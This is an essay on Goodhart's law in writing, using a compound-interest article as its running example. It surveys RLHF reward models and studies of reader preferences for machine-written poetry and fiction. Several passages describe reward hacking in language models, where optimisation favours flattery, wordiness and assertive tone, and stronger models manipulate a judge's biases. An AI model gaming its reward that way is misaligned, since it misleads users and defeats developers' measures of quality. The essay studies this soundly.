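# Goodhart's law in writing: how text optimised to please can stop being good

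## Proxies, goals and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to track its goal less well once it becomes a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and it applies to writing because people judge writing largely by how it feels to read. Suppose a writer drafts several 600-word explanations of compound interest, asks a few dozen readers how satisfying each one was, and keeps the one with the highest average rating. The explanation is meant to help borrowers work out what a loan will cost, but the writer hasn't tested whether readers can do that.

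The goal is the purpose of the writing, which here is to enable readers to work out how much a loan grows. A loan of £1,000 at 2 percent a month, with no repayments for two years, grows to about £1,608. A reader who multiplies 2 percent by 24 months gets £1,480 and has missed the point of the article, even if they enjoyed it. The satisfaction rating is a proxy, a signal that the writer uses in place of the goal because it is quicker to collect. A reader can give a rating in seconds but needs several minutes to work through a loan. The proxy is reasonable because muddled drafts annoy people, so among ordinary drafts, ratings and understanding probably rise together.

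Optimisation pressure is how strongly the writer selects or alters drafts to raise the rating. A writer who keeps the better of two drafts applies light pressure, while one who keeps the best of two hundred, or rewrites the piece after every round of ratings until the score stops climbing, applies much more. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the damage a flawed proxy can do depends on this pressure.

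Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2018) ran an experiment close to this case in *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making*. They wanted to measure financial competence, which they define as how closely people's choices match the ones they would make if they properly understood their options. Each participant watched one of four educational videos, assigned at random, then did paid valuation tasks that revealed how they would choose, and finally took a paid test on compound interest. The lesson being studied raised test scores and appeared to counteract the common habit of underestimating how fast compounding sums grow. Participants even reported using what they had learned, but their financial competence did not improve. In a later version of the study, *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, the lesson improved decisions only when it included practice and feedback.

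This is evidence of a gap between a proxy and a goal, which is weaker than Goodhart's law because the experiment did not select the video that produced the best scores. Still, a knowledge test should be a much better proxy for good borrowing than a satisfaction rating, and even the test failed to track how well people borrowed.

### From a footnote to a proverb

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank soon asked him to find out whether the demand for money (how much of it people want to hold) could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship. The Bank used them as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could keep the money supply in check.

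The equation held for about two years. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (roughly, cash plus most bank deposits) grew far faster than it implied. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the growth to the change of regime itself, because banks that were newly free to compete offered much better interest on deposits, which gave people a new reason to hold them. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, kept working. Goodhart noticed that money-demand equations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and that the one that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

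Goodhart turned this into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* dates the conference to July 1975 and the printed volumes to 1976. Manheim and Garrabrant reproduce the original wording, in which a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

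The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics at around the same time, and may well have made it first. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. In one of his examples, a schools programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils gained on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching, but that they lost this value when the score became the point of the lesson. Reader ratings are plausibly also valuable indicators when no one is writing to raise them.

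Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the spread of auditing in British universities, tidying up a line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

Strathern's version is easier to remember than Goodhart's but a bit less accurate. Goodhart wrote "tend to" in his footnote, and he referred to pressure, which can vary in degree. Strathern's sentence implies that a rating becomes useless as soon as the writer adopts it as a target. That is surely wrong for the compound-interest article, where a rating can still be good for rejecting the two worst drafts while being a poor guide to which of the two best will teach more.

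### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

Campbell's contractors cheated, while the British banks only responded to new rules. Manheim and Garrabrant sort cases like these by four mechanisms, each of which can make the compound-interest article worse in a different way.

Start with plain luck. Suppose the writer has forty drafts, each with an average rating. The rating depends partly on how well the draft explains and partly on accidents, such as an opening anecdote that happened to suit these particular readers. The draft at the top of the list is probably good, and it has probably been lucky too, so it will usually teach less well than its rating suggests. This is *regressional* Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable, since selecting on any inexact measure also selects for the measure's errors. It is usually mild as well. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory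 of rational agents, illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and suggests a simple remedy, which is to discount the score. If luck accounts for half of the variance in the ratings, a draft that scores ten points above average is likely to be about five points better. The writer should still choose it. (That reassurance needs the errors to be well behaved: El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that with bell-curve errors, optimising the proxy merely helps less than expected, whereas with a thick enough tail of extreme errors the goal can fall as the top scores rise.)

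*Extremal* Goodhart is more severe. Suppose the ordinary drafts contain between five and twenty figures each, and those with fewer figures are both more pleasant and easier to learn from. The writer notices the pattern and keeps cutting until the winning draft has no figures, only a lovely image of a snowball rolling downhill, which doesn't help readers price a loan. The original observation was correct for drafts with five to twenty figures, but the writer left that range. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two routes to this failure. The rule may only ever have been a rough fit, good enough for the cases someone had looked at, or the relationship may change past a certain point, as when a wind gauge under-reads in winds stronger than its design allows for. The snowball draft looks like the second kind, because without at least one worked example the reader has nothing to calculate with. *Embedded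 Agency* notes that extremal failure is harder to see coming than the regressional kind, since it involves a sharp change in behaviour. The writer could not have predicted it from ratings of ordinary drafts.

The *causal* variant can arise when there is no 600-word limit. Longer explanations may well be better on average, because a writer who has more to explain uses more words. Informativeness then causes both the length and the quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this example for the answers of language models. A scorer that has picked up the correlation will reward length, and the answers will get longer without getting better. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term a little more strictly, for cases in which somebody intervenes rather than merely selects. The distinction is useful to a writer because picking the longer of two independently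 written drafts will still, more often than not, yield the more informative one, while padding a finished draft only makes it longer.

*Adversarial* Goodhart adds a second person, who has other aims and knows what the measure is. Suppose a consumer website prints whichever explanation its readers rate highest, and a lender submits one that is warm and clear about everything except the fees. It wins because the lender wrote it to get high ratings, and the site's selection rule now serves the lender. A closely related failure comes from paying people by the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant name it after the story, which they call "supposed", of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a prediction formula fitted to honest data, whose inputs people later manipulate at a cost to themselves.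 Any automatic scorer of prose would face the same problem once writers found out which features it counted.

These mechanisms often occur together. The snowball draft may have been lucky in its readers, too.

### Training a language model on preferences

After its first stage of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which does not make it a good assistant. One standard way to improve it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the one they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices as preference data and use them to train a second model, called the reward model. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, and the developers adjust it until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The original model then writes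 a great many answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People need not read any of the answers in this last stage.

The writer let satisfaction stand in for understanding. RLHF involves two such substitutions, because a rater's choice stands in for the goal and the reward model's score then stands in for the rater's choice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes that score as at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes the gap to compression. What people want from an answer is varied and depends on context, but the reward model reduces it to one number. Training then favours easily produced features that reliably went with approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting.

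Scale makes this worse. If readers slightly prefer confident prose, a writer choosing among five drafts ends up with one slightly overconfident article. A reward model that has learned the same preference can apply it to every answer on every subject, and training keeps reinforcing it for as long as the developers let it run. Wang and colleagues describe a typical course of events. Early on, higher scores go with better answers. Under strong optimisation, the model moves towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Lambert uses the term over-optimisation for the resulting pattern, in which the true objective improves and then gets worse while the proxy is still rising. Wordiness and flattery in chatbots are the familiar symptoms.

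The adversarial variant has also become more relevant. Gao and colleagues did not expect it in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose, and they warned that their findings might not apply to stronger models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulating a judge's biases as one of the main forms of the problem.

That judge is often itself a language model, because human raters are slow and expensive. A model can score or compare far more texts than people could, but the training then optimises for one model's approximation of what people value, including its blind spots. Developers can instead reward only what a program can check, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem. For the loan, a checker could confirm that £1,608 is right. But it would give the same credit to an explanation that reached the figure by sound steps and to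 one that guessed it and made up the steps afterwards, and it could not assess whether a reader could repeat the calculation with a different loan.

Optimisation pressure can also arise without training. In best-of-n, a model produces n answers to one request, and only the answer the proxy scores highest is kept. The compound-interest writer did the same with a handful of drafts, which readers scored. A larger n increases the pressure, even though the model itself doesn't change.

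Researchers usually compare how far these methods have pushed a model by using KL divergence, which measures how far a trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is zero if every possible text is as likely as before, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour texts that the original would seldom have produced. Researchers can apply the same measure to best-of-n by treating the selected answers as the outputs of a new model. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does. Developers also use KL divergence as a penalty in RLHF, to keep the model from moving too far from the original as it is trained towards higher scores. The penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction, so the same KL divergence could come from clearer worked examples or from a more soothing tone.

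## Deciding what the writing is for and whose rating counts

A more soothing tone probably improves a bedtime story, but it could easily make a loan explanation worse. Anyone who wants to rate writing, or to train a model on ratings, therefore has to decide what the text is for before choosing the raters.

### Four goals and what it costs to test them

Most writing aims at true beliefs, understanding that readers can use, artistic value or enjoyment, and often at several of these. Each can be tested directly, or almost directly, but doing so takes far more work than asking readers whether they liked the text.

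A news report or a leaflet on a medicine's side effects succeeds if it leaves readers with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. An editor can test this by asking readers questions with independently checked answers before they read, straight afterwards, and again a month later. Preparing the answers takes the most work because they have to cover what the text left out as well as what it included. The lender's article that was clear about everything except the fees might contain no false sentences and still leave readers believing that the loan is cheap.

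The compound-interest article was meant to give readers usable understanding. To test whether it did, the writer can give them a loan that isn't in the article and see whether they can work out its cost without help. The task should resemble the real decision as closely as possible, because participants in the experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues improved on a knowledge test without making better choices.

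Artistic value is much harder to test. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) got fairly close for short passages in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They hired 26 professional writers to read the passages phrase by phrase and judge whether each phrase made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original. A phrase counted as creative only if it passed on all three. A batch of ten passages of about 400 words took a writer two to three hours and cost around $100. Even this method covers only phrases, and people find out whether a whole story is worth rereading by rereading it, perhaps years later.

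When writing is meant to be enjoyed, as jokes and most thrillers are, the direct test is to let people read the whole thing in their own time and see whether they finish it and want another. A rating of a 200-word extract is still a proxy for enjoyment of the book, but a report from someone who has just finished the book is about the most direct evidence available.

For the other three goals, pleasure is a proxy, because a text can become more pleasing without serving them any better. People can enjoy reading a flattering but false history of their own town.

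When a text has several goals, it is harder to see whether pleasing raters has made it better. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares human-written scientific passages with versions reworked by a large language model (LLM). Raters tended to prefer the reworked versions, most of all for clarity and excitement, though many pairs produced no clear preference and individual raters differed a good deal. Clarity is plausibly close to what a scientific paper needs, but excitement is a merit only if the finding is exciting. A rater comparing two paragraphs can't easily tell whether the livelier one overstates the result.

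### Stories that readers enjoy and call kitsch

The gap between pleasure and value is most disputed in fiction. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) try to explain why readers often rate machine-written work above human work even though many people complain that it is hollow. They argue that the models produce kitsch, a word that Munich painters and dealers used from around 1870 for cheap artistic goods.

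They take three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. The first is that kitsch depicts something that already carries a stock emotion, such as childhood, romantic love or grief, so most of the emotion comes from the subject. The second is that people can identify the subject "instantly and effortlessly", which requires competent work in a conventional style. A toddler's copy of the Mona Lisa wouldn't be kitsch because nobody could tell what it was. The third is that kitsch doesn't substantially enrich what people associate with its subject, as when an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet only reminds its owner of a good holiday.

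Klinge and colleagues argue that learning to predict the next word pushes language models towards common phrasings and themes, and that RLHF then pushes them towards whatever raters like. They also argue that a model has no artistic intention of its own. That claim is more contestable, but their experiment doesn't depend on it.

The experiment used ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarised each story in under twenty words and then wrote a new one from the summary alone. In one original, a man called Tom drinks on a park bench, and the reader has to piece together that a child disappeared while he was drunk. In GPT-4o's version, a man called Sam sits in a dark room clutching his dead daughter's stuffed lion, and at the end resolves to honour her memory by changing.

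In a pilot study with 60 readers, 50.7 percent of votes named the GPT-4o story as the kitschier of the pair, close to an even split. But the definitions participants had written down showed that they meant quite different things by "kitsch". In the main study, 101 readers therefore began by picking one of four definitions. Each then read five pairs of stories without knowing who had written which, and said which story in each pair was kitschier by that definition and which they had enjoyed more.

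Readers enjoyed the GPT-4o story more in 67 percent of ratings, and this did not differ significantly between the four groups. Their judgements of kitsch differed a lot:

| What the reader took "kitsch" to mean | Readers | Ratings that named the GPT-4o story as kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged content | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy, instantly accessible reading | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
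| Niche taste, quirky or ironic | 27 | 42.2% |
| All readers | 101 | 59.5% |

These are shares of ratings, so 85.1 percent means 149 of the first group's 175 judgements. The definitions in the top two rows match Kulka's first two criteria. Readers who took kitsch to mean easy reading were more likely to prefer a story when they found it the kitschier one. They had an estimated 80 percent chance of preferring the GPT-4o story when they found it kitschier, and a 52 percent chance when they found the human story kitschier. Readers in the "bad art" group were much less likely to prefer a story when they found it the kitschier one, and their corresponding figures were 28.6 percent and 90.7 percent.

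In the "bad art" row, readers were judging quality, and they named the prize-winning human story as the poorer work in 68 percent of their ratings. This counts against the conclusion that readers enjoyed the worse story. None of the four definitions covered Kulka's third criterion, which bears most directly on artistic value. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can enjoy a story while recognising that it uses familiar ways of getting a reaction, but the claim that the story is worth less as art rests on Kulka's argument.

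The study was also limited to one model, now well behind the best, and ten pairs of very short stories in English. GPT-4o's summary of the park-bench story began "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair", which is close to an instruction to write a tearjerker. The wording matters because, according to preliminary findings in *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompt and the workflow. Readers also don't always prefer machine writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people scored human and machine stories blind on eleven dimensions of creativity, and the scores differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machine stories.

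### Lay readers and trained writers

The best-known result of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, took five poems each by ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT-3.5 write five more in the style of each, keeping the first five it produced. When 1,634 people tried to tell the human poems from the AI poems, they were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly below chance. Another 696 people rated ten of the poems on fourteen qualities. The AI-generated poems scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale for overall quality, and higher on every other quality except originality, where there was no significant difference.

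Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for the incoherence of a machine. Nine in ten participants in the guessing experiment read poetry at most a few times a year.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis read the whole set and was appalled. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) points out that a crude rule would have sorted the poems with about 88 percent accuracy by attributing a poem to the machine if it was a single couplet, a Shakespearean sonnet, or a run of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The participants didn't know what to look for, but someone who did could have told the poems apart easily. Davis also suspects that the human poems were at a disadvantage because most of the chosen poets never wrote for a mass audience, and that Kipling or Frost might have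 done better.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon then ran the comparison with both kinds of reader in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 admired authors in passages of up to 450 words, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample excerpts. The 28 writers (who never judged their own work) and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which ones people had written.

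The trained writers favoured the human passage for writing quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers favoured the machine-written one by odds of 1.8 to one.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and the trained writers began to prefer the machine's passages. Their estimated chance of picking the machine's passage for quality rose to 58 percent, and that of the general readers to 70 percent. This seems to be partly because the extra training removed clichés. An automatic detector had flagged 97 percent of the earlier machine passages as machine-written, but it flagged only 3 percent of the new ones. The experts had therefore disliked the earlier passages for a particular manner of writing, which further training could change.

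Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyse the reasons judges gave. The experiment is apparently the same one, with a smaller group of 131 lay judges, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed, were well organised or were easier to follow. One, given an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were "unbearably long", although Wallace is known for very long sentences. The experts wrote more, quoted more, and discussed the narrator's point of view and particular images. They also agreed with one another more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, experts' agreement about writing quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, depending on the condition, and lay judges' was between 0.07 and 0.22.

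Who should judge a text depends on its goal. If the goal is to entertain general readers, the ratings of the 516 matter most, and those of the 28 novelists-in-training matter little. The compound-interest article should be judged by borrowers who need to work out what a loan will cost, rather than by either group. Trained writers have the best claim to judge artistic value, because they noticed features that the others missed. Even then, their ratings are a proxy, because all 28 came through the same sort of programme and may share its tastes, and they judged short imitations of other people's styles.

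One automatic measure of originality, counting word sequences that rarely or never occur in a huge collection of text, is a poor alternative for a writer who distrusts both groups. Saakyan and colleagues found that unusual phrases were somewhat more likely to strike their professional writers as creative, but only about 9 percent of the ratings for the most unusual quarter of phrases were "creative". GPT-5, for example, described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a rare phrase that the judges marked as wrong for its context. In a small side test with five passages from each model, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 had about half the human odds of producing a phrase that the writers found creative.

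### What the author's name does to a rating

Most of these comparisons were blind, and results can change when readers think they know who wrote the text. Porter and Machery randomly labelled poems as written by a person or a machine for some participants, so some labels were false. Readers who believed a machine wrote a poem rated its overall quality about 0.8 points lower than readers who believed a person wrote it. That difference is nearly as large as the one-point advantage the machine's poems had.

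In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each and asked 556 people which passage better matched the named style. Without labels, people chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3 percent of the time. With correct labels the figure was 47.8 percent, and with the labels swapped it was 61.5 percent, a difference of nearly fourteen points for the same passages. Some of that difference may be due to Queneau's prestige, because the human label named him. The researchers tried neutral wording only on language models (which favoured the human label even more strongly than people did).

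Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, found that 126 Czech readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were machine-written, though the machine's poems did at least as well on average. But the readers had to guess who wrote each poem, so they may have guessed it was a machine because they disliked the poem. In *Know Your Author* (2026), Todasco and Cesare randomly assigned labels to two short, cheerful stories, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point index, 254 readers gave an average of 4.72 to stories labelled human, 4.52 to those labelled AI and 4.37 to those with no label. These differences could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. The label did change how long readers thought the story took to write, typically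 148 minutes for the human author and 6 for the machine.

It is safest to hide the author when comparing texts, unless authorship is part of the goal. People value a letter of condolence partly because a particular person wrote it, and a blind rating leaves that out.

### What quick votes reward

Much of the preference data used in RLHF comes from quick side-by-side votes, which favour qualities a reader can take in at once, such as length and tidy formatting. Checking a claim, however, takes minutes, and following an argument to its end takes longer.

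In March 2026 *The New York Times* ran a quiz of this type, with passages by people and by AI. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54 percent preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this as support for their own result, but the support is rather thin. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, noted that the passages were short and isolated, so they had no need to stay coherent for long. Readers who see only a paragraph can't judge whether a plot holds together over a whole book. A blog post, *AI or Humans?* (2026), objected that the AI had also selected the human passages it competed against, and that some of them weren't especially good.

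In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that paid raters underestimated the number of factual errors in answers with a more assertive tone.

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has the largest public collection of quick votes. Visitors to the website type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Haverals and Martin describe LMArena as the field's most widely cited leaderboard, and it has a separate ranking for creative writing. The basic method gives each model a score, chosen so that the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. If voters like long answers, a model that writes them gets a higher score.

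In August 2024 the people who run the leaderboard introduced a correction called style control. They added four measured differences between the two answers to the calculation: length, and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. In simplified form,

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (weight for length × difference in length) + (the same for headings, lists and bold text)

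The length difference is relative, so 600 words against 200 counts the same as 300 against 100. The calculation estimates all the strengths and weights together from the votes. The corrected strengths predict how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest weight. A fair part of the original ranking had depended on presentation. When the operators corrected for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

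Style control corrects only for the features someone thought to count, so charm, flattery and an assertive tone still earn votes. It may also remove too much, since a formula based only on word count will discount a useful extra example along with the padding. It is best treated as a check on how far a ranking depends on style. A ranking deserves more trust if it stays much the same after the correction, and needs a slower test if it doesn't.

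Developers can also deliberately optimise for votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place with long, chatty answers full of emoji. When the publicly released version was entered later, it ranked around thirty-second.

### The objection from taste

One objection to treating enjoyment as only a proxy for quality is that, if people read two stories and enjoy one more, it is unclear what further fact could make it the worse story. "Kitsch" might just be a rude name for what other people like. Even Davis, who finds the ChatGPT poems staggeringly banal and the real Whitman incomparably better, allows that preferring the cheerful, shallow one "may be perfectly reasonable".

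The objection has some historical support. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of an experiment from the 1920s, in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students poems with the authors' names removed. The students were cool towards a sonnet by John Donne, then at the height of his reputation, and rather liked a sentimental ballad from a padre's book of verse. Orwell took this as proof that many poetry lovers can't tell good from bad. A sceptic could equally say that readers had admired Donne's poems because of his reputation.

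The objection fails when the writing is meant to give readers true beliefs or an understanding they can use. A borrower who loved the snowball article and expects to owe £1,480 will still owe about £1,608.

A story meant to entertain succeeds if its readers enjoy it, whatever critics think. But the writer still has to decide which readers to please. The 67 percent figure in the kitsch study means that about a third of ratings favoured the human story, and an author writing for the readers who gave those ratings should ignore the average.

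Artistic value is the difficult case. Citing the experts' authority is a weak reply, since that authority is what is in dispute. David Hume offered a better one in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), using a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. On this view, good critics notice things that are really in the work and that others can then check. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's observations fit this view, since their experts often independently picked out the same trait in a passage, such as dialogue followed by a needless explanation of what it meant.

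A sceptic can grant that a text has a real flaw and still ask why anyone should mind it. The best answer appeals to the reader's own standards. One of the writers in that study, on learning that they had preferred machine-written passages, worried that they had gone for "the easier as opposed to the more unique". This writer was judging their first choice by values they already held, not by a critic's. On this account, how good a story is depends on what its readers would think of it after reading it closely, comparing it with others and coming back to it later. Enjoyment on a first reading is a fallible proxy for that judgement.

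The reply works only if considered judgements converge at least roughly. The agreement among the 28 writers was well above chance, but it could come from shared schooling. Some people will also reread both stories, see every cliché a critic points out, and still prefer Sam and the stuffed lion. The objection holds for them, because they haven't overlooked anything. But the rating still fails as a measure of artistic value, because a vote after one quick reading can't distinguish those readers from the ones who would have changed their minds.

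## What a pleasing feeling tells the writer and the reader

Most writers have no panel of judges, so they rely on their own sense of whether a paragraph reads well, and they tend to stop revising once it seems to. Readers use much the same sense to decide that they have understood something and can move on.

Two essays disagree about how far to trust a pleasing feeling. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham thinks writers should follow it closely, because prose that sounds good is more likely to be right. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks the feeling of clarity is dangerous, because people use it to decide when to stop thinking, and others can fake it.

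### Graham's case for revising by ear

In *Good Writing*, Graham (2025) uses "right" to mean more than true. An essay gets its ideas right if it also draws the conclusions that matter most and explores each in enough detail. Graham argues from experience that sounding good and being right are related. Anyone who pushes hard on one of two unrelated qualities eventually has to sacrifice the other, but Graham never has to choose between the sentence that sounds best and the one that expresses the idea best.

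Graham draws part of his explanation from laying out a book. When a section ran one line over the page, he rewrote it to be a line shorter, and he always preferred the result. The constraint was arbitrary, but it still improved the text because a writer who has to redo a passage won't accept a version that is less true. Graham compares this to shaking a bin of odd-shaped objects. The shakes are random, but the objects end up better packed because gravity stops them from settling more loosely, just as the writer's refusal stops the passage from becoming less true.

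Mistakes are also easier to find in prose that flows. Graham rereads some passages 50 or 100 times, looking for anything that feels wrong. In a draft of the essay, one paragraph repeated several phrases from the one before it. When Graham finally got annoyed enough to fix the repetition, he found a problem in the ideas too.

Graham argues that when an essay's rhythm sounds wrong, it may be a sign that the thought is wrong, because an essay is a tidied-up train of thought in which simple ideas suit short sentences and subtle ones need longer ones. This assumes that writers can tell a rhythm that suits the thought from one that is merely pleasant.

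Graham limits the argument to writing that the author uses to develop ideas. Someone who runs an experiment and then writes it up can write badly about good ideas, and so can the author of a textbook, who is describing other people's. The writer of the loan article is in the textbook author's position, because the mathematics of compound interest was settled long ago. Graham's argument therefore gives them little reason to think that the best-sounding draft will teach the most.

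The other limit is honesty. Graham accepts that a liar can write something beautiful and false by almost believing it and reasoning well from a false premise. His example is the claim that immigrants take other people's jobs, which would be true if the number of jobs in a country were fixed. He therefore claims only that good-sounding writing is more likely to be internally consistent, and adds that consistency and truth converge if the writer is honest.

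I would be wrong to read that last step as safe, because an honest writer can be mistaken.

A writer who sincerely believes that 2 percent a month for 24 months comes to 48 percent can write a consistent, graceful article that is wrong by £128 on £1,000, because it ignores compounding. A pleasing feeling is therefore a sign of truth only if the writer is honest and can also tell, on rereading, when an idea is false.

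Graham also says that the ideas in clumsy writing are usually wrong. This claim is hard to reconcile with his exception for write-ups of experiments, and it is unfair to people writing in a second language.

A forum reply, also titled *Good Writing*, accepts that fixing sentences sometimes fixes ideas, but asks how often this happens and how much it helps. Time spent on sound could instead go to something that might improve the ideas more, such as checking a source. The reply asks for case studies in which improving the flow also improved the thinking. Graham's closest example is the anecdote about repeated phrases, but he doesn't show the text before and after the edit. The reply still calls the claim plausible enough to try, but raises the concern that high standards of style put people off writing at all.

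The lack of examples matters because Graham alone judged whether each rewrite was better. A smoother version would probably have felt better to him whether or not the ideas had improved.

### Nguyen on clarity as a signal to stop

Nguyen (2021) points out in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people don't have time to get to the bottom of every question, so they need a rough way to judge when they have thought about something enough. Nguyen suggests that they often go by feeling, investigating further when they are confused and stopping when things seem clear. Nguyen calls this a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. If it is right, anyone who can give people a feeling of clarity without understanding can get them to stop investigating before they find the flaws.

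To work out how someone might do this, Nguyen asks what real understanding involves. A person who understands a subject sees how the facts connect and can use a mental model to make predictions and classify new cases. Understanding produces two kinds of pleasant experience. *Cognitive epiphany* is the moment when the person sees how scattered information fits together. *Cognitive facility* is the continuing ease with which they then move between ideas, explain new events and pass the explanation on.

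Suppose a personal-finance book blames all money trouble on "sleepy money", meaning any pound that isn't earning. Nguyen argues that a system of thought can imitate epiphany by offering categories that are easy to apply and that connect neatly. Readers of the book can sort their savings account and their car within minutes, and facts that used to puzzle them seem to fit. A system can imitate facility by offering a quick explanation for whatever comes up. The readers can now say why a neighbour is broke and why the bank raised its rates. Because the phrase is catchy, they can also explain the idea to friends, which feels like a further sign that they have understood, even though they still can't work out what a loan will cost.

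Nguyen's main example is the conspiracy theory, which can explain any event, including its critics' objections. One flat-Earth believer told CNN that the theory gives people "a better handle on life and the universe". But the deception doesn't have to be intentional. At a university where Nguyen once taught, students' multiple-choice test results fed automatically into scores for the department and the whole institution. Entering the marks gave a satisfying sense of making a clear case for the teaching in terms everyone there would accept, but the scores left out much of what makes an education good.

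Fakers have two advantages over honest authors. Their system needs to hold up only until the reader stops looking, and they can change anything that spoils the effect, while honest authors have to keep the awkward parts that are true. The danger is also greater on subjects where mistakes are harder to notice. A bad theory of bridge-building soon produces collapsed bridges, but a bad theory of morality or of a complicated social problem may never fail so obviously.

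### Easy reading and judged truth

Psychologists have studied the simplest part of this feeling, *processing fluency*, which is the ease with which someone takes in information. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz (1999) in which people judged whether factual statements printed in black or yellow on white were true. They judged the yellow statements, which were harder to read, true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not the statements were true.

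Repeating a statement has a similar effect, and so does easy-to-understand speech. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, the most common explanation is that people have learned from experience that ease tends to go with truth. Nguyen cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who conclude that ease is a good guide to truth for people who meet more true statements than false ones, and a better guide as the proportion of true statements rises.

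Ease also seems mildly pleasant. *Is it all about the feeling?* describes an experiment in which people read groups of three words while sensors recorded their facial muscle activity. When the words belonged together, the smiling muscle was more active and the frowning muscle relaxed.

Rhyme is closer to prose style than ink colour is. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 30 experiments, includes one by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhymed aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. This is a problem for Graham's argument, because the rhyme made the sayings seem truer without improving the thought.

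These effects may matter less outside the laboratory. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* argues that there is little reason to expect contrived differences in legibility to harm real studying, and recommends comparing more natural differences, such as those between good and bad lecturers.

### Fluent lectures and the feeling of learning

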